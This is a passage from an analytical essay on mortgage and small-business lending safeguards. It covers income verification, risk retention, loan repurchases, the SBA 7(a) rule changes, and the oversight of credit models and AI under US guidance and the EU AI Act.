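Mian and Sufi (2017) show why outside records matter. In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion of 2002 to 2005*, they compared growth in the income that home buyers reported on mortgage applications with income growth in tax records for the same ZIP codes. Between 1991 and 2007 the two normally rose together, but from 2002 to 2005 reported income grew faster where income in the tax records grew more slowly. Places with large gaps later had high default rates. This fits the larger errors that Rajan and colleagues found on loans with little proof of income, largely in the same ZIP codes.

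It is harder to show that the rule itself reduced defaults, because private investors had almost stopped buying new mortgage securities by 2008, and most stated-income lending had stopped with them. The rule therefore mainly preserved a check that lenders had already restored, and it will matter most when they next want to drop it.

The rule also discouraged high debt-to-income ratios, but the evidence for that part is weaker. Lenders get the strongest legal protection for "qualified mortgages". Originally, the borrower's debt payments on these loans could not exceed 43% of income unless Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy the loan. In *Regulating Household Leverage* (2020), DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon estimated that this limit eliminated 15% of the affected loans and reduced borrowing in 20% of those that remained. They calculated that it would have lowered defaults in the housing crisis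 only slightly. Regulators later replaced the 43% limit with a test based on the loan's price, but they kept the duty to verify income.

### Making lenders keep some of the risk

The Dodd-Frank Act also requires companies that turn loans into securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. This rule is meant to restore lenders' motive to screen borrowers, which they lose when they sell all of the risk.

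Whether 5% is enough depends on which 5% the company keeps. In the earlier example, screening cost $800 per loan and prevented $3,200 in losses. A company that keeps 5% of every layer of the securities avoids only $160 of losses by screening, so it still won't screen. If it keeps the layer that takes the first losses, it could bear most or all of the $3,200, and screening would be worth the cost. The US rule allows either choice, or a mixture.

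*The Impact of Risk Retention Regulation on the Underwriting of Securitized Mortgages* (Furfine, 2020) examines commercial mortgages, such as loans on offices and shops. After the risk retention rule took effect, these loans were smaller relative to the property's value and borrowers had more income to cover their payments, which suggests more careful lending. Interest rates were also markedly higher. Commercial lending may have changed for other reasons at the same time, but this evidence is more direct than what exists for most of the safeguards here.

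The rule barely touches home loans, because it exempts qualified mortgages and the securities that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac guarantee, as long as the government controls and supports those two companies. In 2011 regulators proposed exempting only home loans with a down payment of at least 20%, but they later dropped that condition. Dropping it weakened the rule if, as Foote and colleagues argue, a large down payment protects a lender better than a low debt-to-income ratio does. In 2018 a federal appeals court also freed many managers of securities backed by corporate loans from the 5% requirement.

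### Sampling loans and sending back the bad ones

For most home loans, repurchase liability has to give sellers the incentive to screen loans carefully that risk retention provides elsewhere. Repurchase liability depends on quality control sampling, because a seller has little to fear from its promise to take back bad loans if the buyer never checks them.

In the earlier example, a lender profited from knowingly selling a defective loan as long as the chance of a repurchase stayed below 6%. If the buyer reviews a random 10% of loans and catches 70% of the defects, that chance is 7%, so the sale is no longer profitable. If the buyer reviews only 5%, the chance falls to 3.5% and the sale is profitable again.

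Repurchases after 2008 were large but late. In January 2013, Bank of America agreed to pay Fannie Mae about $3.6 billion in cash and buy back $6.75 billion of loans to settle claims on mortgages that Countrywide and Bank of America had made between 2000 and 2008. By then the Countrywide division that ran the High Speed Swim Lane had been gone for years, so the settlement could not lead it to correct its lending.

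That same month, at their regulator's direction, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began doing most of their loan reviews soon after buying a loan rather than when it defaulted, so a lender could hear about a bad practice while still using it. In return, they released lenders from many of their promises once a borrower had made 36 months of acceptable payments. This trade is sensible because a default in the fifth year is more likely to come from a lost job than from a forged pay stub. It is less safe while house prices are rising, because three years of good payments are then weaker evidence that the loan was sound.

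Loan quality improved. In Countrywide's day, the two companies found material defects in 18% to 25% of the loans they bought. In recent years ACES Quality Management, which sells quality control software, has reported critical defects in roughly 1% to 2.5% of the loans that lenders review themselves. The two measures use different definitions and reviewers, so the true improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The share of Fannie Mae's single-family loans that were seriously delinquent, meaning at least three months behind or in foreclosure, fell from a peak of 5.59% in February 2010 to 0.56% at the end of 2024.

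Much of this would have happened without better checking. The average credit score on loans that Fannie Mae bought rose from about 716 in 2007 to about 761 in 2012, as lenders turned away weaker applicants. House prices more than doubled nationally between 2012 and 2022, so borrowers in trouble could usually sell. Loans made under the new arrangement have not yet been through a long national fall in prices.

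Fear of having to repurchase loans was one of several reasons lenders refused a large number of borrowers. Researchers at the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that lenders would have made 5.2 million more mortgages between 2009 and 2014 if they had kept the standards of 2001, though some of those borrowers would have defaulted.

Since late 2016, Fannie Mae has offered faster relief by releasing lenders from liability for an income figure as soon as its software validates the figure with data from an outside vendor. Checking income at the source is usually better than reading a pay stub, but once the software has validated a figure, nobody at the lender has a financial reason to doubt it.

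### The Small Business Administration changes its mind

A similar bargain went wrong at the US Small Business Administration, whose main loan program, 7(a), guarantees part of each loan that private lenders make to small firms. In 2023 the agency loosened the program in two ways.

In April the SBA changed its rules to let lenders judge borrowers by their credit record, their earnings or cash flow, their equity and collateral, or any combination of these (Sexton (2023), in *SBA Hot Topic Tuesday*). The agency also deleted its detailed list of factors for assessing creditworthiness, according to a summary by NAGGL, the lenders' trade association. Lenders were to apply the same methods they used for their own similar loans without a guarantee, a policy the agency called "Do What You Do".

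On August 1, 2023, the agency also took over from lenders the decision about whether an applicant was eligible. Its software compared applications with outside databases and returned an error code when something looked wrong. SBA's *Business loan program improvements* (2023) promised lenders "timely assurance" that the businesses were eligible. If the software cleared an applicant who later turned out to be ineligible, the agency could not refuse the lender's claim on the guarantee for that reason.

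The SBA Office of Inspector General's *SBA's Screening of 7(a) Loan Applications Under its Risk Mitigation Framework* (2026) found that the software did not check whether a firm was run for profit or was small enough to qualify, and that it screened for only 5 of 19 ineligible types of business. Managers said they didn't have all the necessary data in electronic form. Lenders had previously documented those points themselves but no longer had to.

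People reviewed the cases that the software flagged, but they often relied on the lender's own account. Inspectors examined 188 loans with cleared error codes and found that 71, or 38%, lacked the documents to support clearing the codes. Most of the 71 involved a possible link to another business, which could make the applicant too large to qualify. Reviewers accepted the lender's memorandum without asking for tax returns or sales contracts unless something in the file contradicted it. The 38% measures missing documents, so some or all of those borrowers may have been eligible.

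Managers also told the inspectors that they had counted on later reviews, including the one done when a lender claims on a guarantee. But agency policy kept that review from rejecting a loan for ineligibility once the software had cleared it. The agency approved and paid out 73,302 loans worth about $32 billion this way by the end of 2024. It has agreed to flag all of them for review if their lenders make a claim, though officials said they would seek repayment where the lender had known of the problem.

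The government's *7(a) Loan Guarantees Approvals* also shows a fall in the accuracy rate, from 99.0% in fiscal year 2022 to 93.9% in fiscal year 2025. Missing paperwork can count against a loan, so this rate does not measure defaults. The sample for fiscal 2021 ran from April 2020 to March 2021. If later samples kept the same calendar, the 2025 figure covers loans approved before the agency changed course.

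### What came back

The new rules took effect on June 1, 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, lenders again had to verify eligibility, and they had to check financial information for every loan, usually against tax transcripts. The agency required collateral for loans above $50,000 instead of $500,000, and owners had to put in 10% of the cost of a start-up or a change of ownership. It also raised the minimum business credit score from 155 to 165 and lowered the ceiling for simplified "small" loans from $500,000 to $350,000, which sent more applications to full underwriting.

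The agency then stopped using its own credit score for these small loans. SBA's *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026), in effect since March 1, 2026, requires the lender to write a credit memorandum, show that the firm's cash flow is at least 1.10 times its debt payments, and read two months of bank activity to confirm the debts.

Suppose a restaurant has $66,000 of yearly cash flow and reports $60,000 of yearly debt payments. The ratio of cash flow to debt payments is exactly 1.10, so it passes. If the bank statements show another $1,000 a month going to a lender the owner didn't report, the payments are $72,000 and the ratio is 0.92. A credit score might not have revealed that debt.

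This restores verification more clearly than it restores human judgment. Lenders may still use a scoring model if their regulator permits it, they use it for similar loans of their own, and it doesn't rely only on consumer credit scores. They have to record the score and the range they accept, which a later reviewer can test. The notice doesn't require a person to write the memorandum, and a language model could draft one. In the same week, by contrast, Freddie Mac's *Selling Updates* (2026) removed a broad requirement for a written analysis of borrowers' income and assets.

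### Did the loosened rules cause the defaults?

The agency said it acted because losses were rising. In March 2025, it announced that defaults and delinquencies had "roughly doubled" and that the program had a negative cash flow of about $397 million in fiscal 2024, its first in 13 years (SBA, 2025). It blamed weak underwriting and the previous administration's decision to waive lenders' fees, which cost more than $460 million from 2022 to 2024. The shortfall therefore doesn't measure bad underwriting alone, since the program would have had much more cash if it had collected the fees.

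The doubling also depends on the starting year. Lumos Data's *SBA Defaults Analysis* (2025) gives annual default rates of 1.7% in 2022, 2.8% in 2023 and 3.7% in 2024. The rate was also 2.8% in 2019, and pandemic aid kept it unusually low between 2019 and 2023. Measured from 2019, the rate rose by about a third. The highest rates in 2024, at 5.3%, were on loans made in fiscal 2018 and 2019, years before the rules changed. As interest rates went up, defaults rose much more sharply on variable-rate loans, which make up most of the program's loans, than on fixed-rate ones.

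Lumos did find signs that the new rules mattered. It took 5,000 loans from each of fiscal 2018, 2022 and 2024 and used its own risk model to predict how they would perform if lenders had made them all at the same time. The 2024 loans were consistently the riskiest. The increase came from banks and credit unions, while nonbank lenders, which the agency had singled out for blame, made loans about as risky as before. But these are predictions from a company that sells credit models, and the actual first-year default rate on the 2024 loans was in line with earlier years.

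Losses have kept growing. The government's *7(a) Loan Guarantees Purchases* shows that payments on guarantees rose from $707 million in fiscal 2022 to $2,116 million in fiscal 2025. Cobalt Intelligence's *SBA Chief Loeffler Pushes Congress to Double the $5 Million Loan Cap*, a vendor's newsletter that cites Lumos, reports a default rate of 4.8% for the 12 months to March 2026, the highest since 2013. Many of the loans now defaulting are older than the restored checks, so the losses don't show that the checks failed. When a small Georgia bank failed in 2026, its problem loans included variable-rate loans from 2020 and 2021 and a group made after the rules loosened in 2023, according to American Banker's *Georgia bank saw increase in problem SBA loans before it failed*.

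The 2023 changes probably made lending riskier, but the agency's figures don't show by how much. A better test will be possible in a few years. Loans between $350,000 and $500,000 lost their simplified treatment in June 2025, while larger loans never had it. If defaults on the smaller loans fall relative to defaults on the larger ones, fuller underwriting is a likely cause.

### The missing small loans

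The drawback, a drop in lending, appeared sooner. In the first nine months of fiscal 2026, the agency approved 40,824 of these loans, 30% fewer than a year earlier, according to Coleman (2026), in *Main Street Monday*. A government shutdown halted approvals in October, but they were still down 25% with that month excluded. The average loan grew by 12% to $535,034. A fact sheet from the Senate Small Business Committee (2026), which is openly hostile to the administration, reports that lending in small amounts fell by more than 36% after the changes.

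Small loans are hurt most because careful review costs about as much for them as for large ones. If full underwriting costs $3,000, that is 2% of a $150,000 loan but 0.3% of a $1 million loan. The dollar total recovered faster than the number of loans. Approvals reached $8.49 billion in the first quarter of 2026, the same as a year earlier, according to S&P Global.

Coleman points to two causes besides underwriting: the exit of BayFirst, a bank that made nearly 2,000 of these loans a year, and a ban on lending to businesses owned by people who aren't citizens. Some of the lost loans would have failed, and the underwriting change was meant to prevent those. Nobody can say how many would have been repaid. Unlike the Chinese lender that brought loan officers back to find good borrowers, the Small Business Administration was trying to stop losses, and its published figures cover only losses.

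### Telling people why they were refused

Unlike most of these safeguards, a duty to give reasons helps the people whom a cautious lender turns away. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, a US lender generally has 30 days to tell a consumer about a refusal. It must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. It can't just say the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. The duty still applies when the lender uses a complicated model.

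The best evidence that letting people dispute their records can correct errors comes from credit reports. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 1,001 consumers reviewed their reports with expert help and disputed the errors they found. About one in five got an error corrected, and about one in twenty moved into a better credit tier as a result. With help, then, ordinary people can find mistakes that the institutions holding their data missed.

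But these consumers had help and saw the whole report. A refused applicant gets only a short list of reasons, and Mr. Hale may not guess that "excessive obligations" refers to somebody else's car. The duty to report reasons also doesn't require the lender to count successful disputes or look for the same error in other files, so the lender can correct Mr. Hale's record without learning from the error.

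### Rules for the model itself

In April 2011 two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. They asked banks to examine each model's logic, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. They also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence to get the model changed. Countrywide's reviewers were informed but lacked that influence.

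Regulators replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the general advice on testing, monitoring and governance, but is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It states that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to fifteen years of experience and advances in modeling. Regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

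The new guidance covers statistical scorecards but excludes software that only applies fixed rules with no statistical or financial theory behind them. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that a bank uses to read pay stubs, although such a model's mistakes are harder to trace than a scorecard's.

On November 4, 2026, the OCC partly filled this gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework (OCC, 2026) follows a recent presidential order in using "Super Intelligence" for what most people call AI, and it covers uses including credit decisions. It suggests judging a system's risk by what happens if it fails and how much it can do without a person, not by how sophisticated it is. It also distinguishes a person who approves an action before it happens from one who monitors the system and can step in. But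 the framework mostly describes what banks "may" do and sets no enforceable standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

There is little public evidence on whether these rules reduce bad decisions. Banks keep their model reviews private, so outsiders can't compare well-checked models with badly checked ones. The case for the rules is that models drift and contain coding errors, as at Moody's, and that somebody has to look for those problems.

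Automated property valuations are subject to a firmer rule. Since October 1, 2025, lenders and loan buyers that use them for many home-loan decisions have had to maintain controls that ensure confidence in the estimates, protect against manipulated data, avoid conflicts of interest and comply with laws against discrimination. They must also test random samples. Random testing suits valuations unusually well because, when a lender refuses an applicant, the house will often sell to somebody else within months, and the lender can then compare its estimate with the sale price.

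### Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's rules for AI

Many of the largest mortgage lenders aren't banks, so the bank guidance doesn't apply to them, but the loan buyers' rules do. Freddie Mac's AI rules took effect on March 3, 2026. Fannie Mae's took effect on August 6, according to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*.

Fannie Mae requires each lender to have written policies with a named owner who reviews them at least once a year. The lender must also tell Fannie Mae, on request, which AI it uses, for what purpose and with what safeguards. This disclosure could be valuable because Fannie Mae could find that fifty lenders use the same document reader and that their loans share the same defect, while each lender can see only its own errors.

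Freddie Mac asks for more. Lenders must show that they map, measure and manage the risks of AI, according to National Mortgage News' *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*. They must also meet specific operational controls and audit standards and indemnify Freddie Mac for certain losses, as Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* explains. The duty to cover losses may well do more than the policies, because a lender can write a good policy and ignore it, as Countrywide did with its own 4% standard, but it will notice having to pay. Both sets of rules are too recent to have produced results.

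### Does requiring a human help?

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including those that judge individuals' creditworthiness. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. Article 26 requires the institutions that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act exempts AI that detects financial fraud, so it covers a lender's gatekeeping model but may not cover a model that only looks for forged pay stubs.

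The Act originally applied these duties to credit scoring from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027, so there is no record yet of how they work in practice.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green reviewed 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions, insist on human discretion or require "meaningful" human involvement. The evidence suggests that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and rarely recognize the difference. The policy then makes a flawed system look respectable. A government agency can answer critics by pointing to the official who signs each decision, and that official takes the blame when the system fails.

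When Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, the agency reversed 85% of those made by the computer alone but only 44% of those an investigator had also seen. Human involvement went with a much lower error rate, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, nearly half of the people in the second group had been wrongly accused.

Supporters of oversight duties can reply that Green's evidence comes largely from people who lacked the time, training or authority to do the job, and that Article 26 is written to provide these. Suppliers, for example, improved their results once they were allowed to adjust a model's credit limits. A legal duty also makes it harder for a company to remove underwriters to speed up lending, as Countrywide did. These are good arguments for giving reviewers real power, but they are weaker as a defense of the law as written, which doesn't cover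 how reviewers are paid or how much time they get per file.

Green would instead require that, before adopting an algorithm, an institution justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would have a chance to review both claims. The objection is that gathering this evidence takes time. At the auto lender, software working without underwriters produced fewer defaults than the underwriters did, so waiting for proof that people could supervise it would have meant more bad loans.

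A lender could meet much of Green's demand at modest cost by testing its reviewers with planted errors, but Articles 14 and 26 don't set a minimum share of errors that the person in charge must catch.
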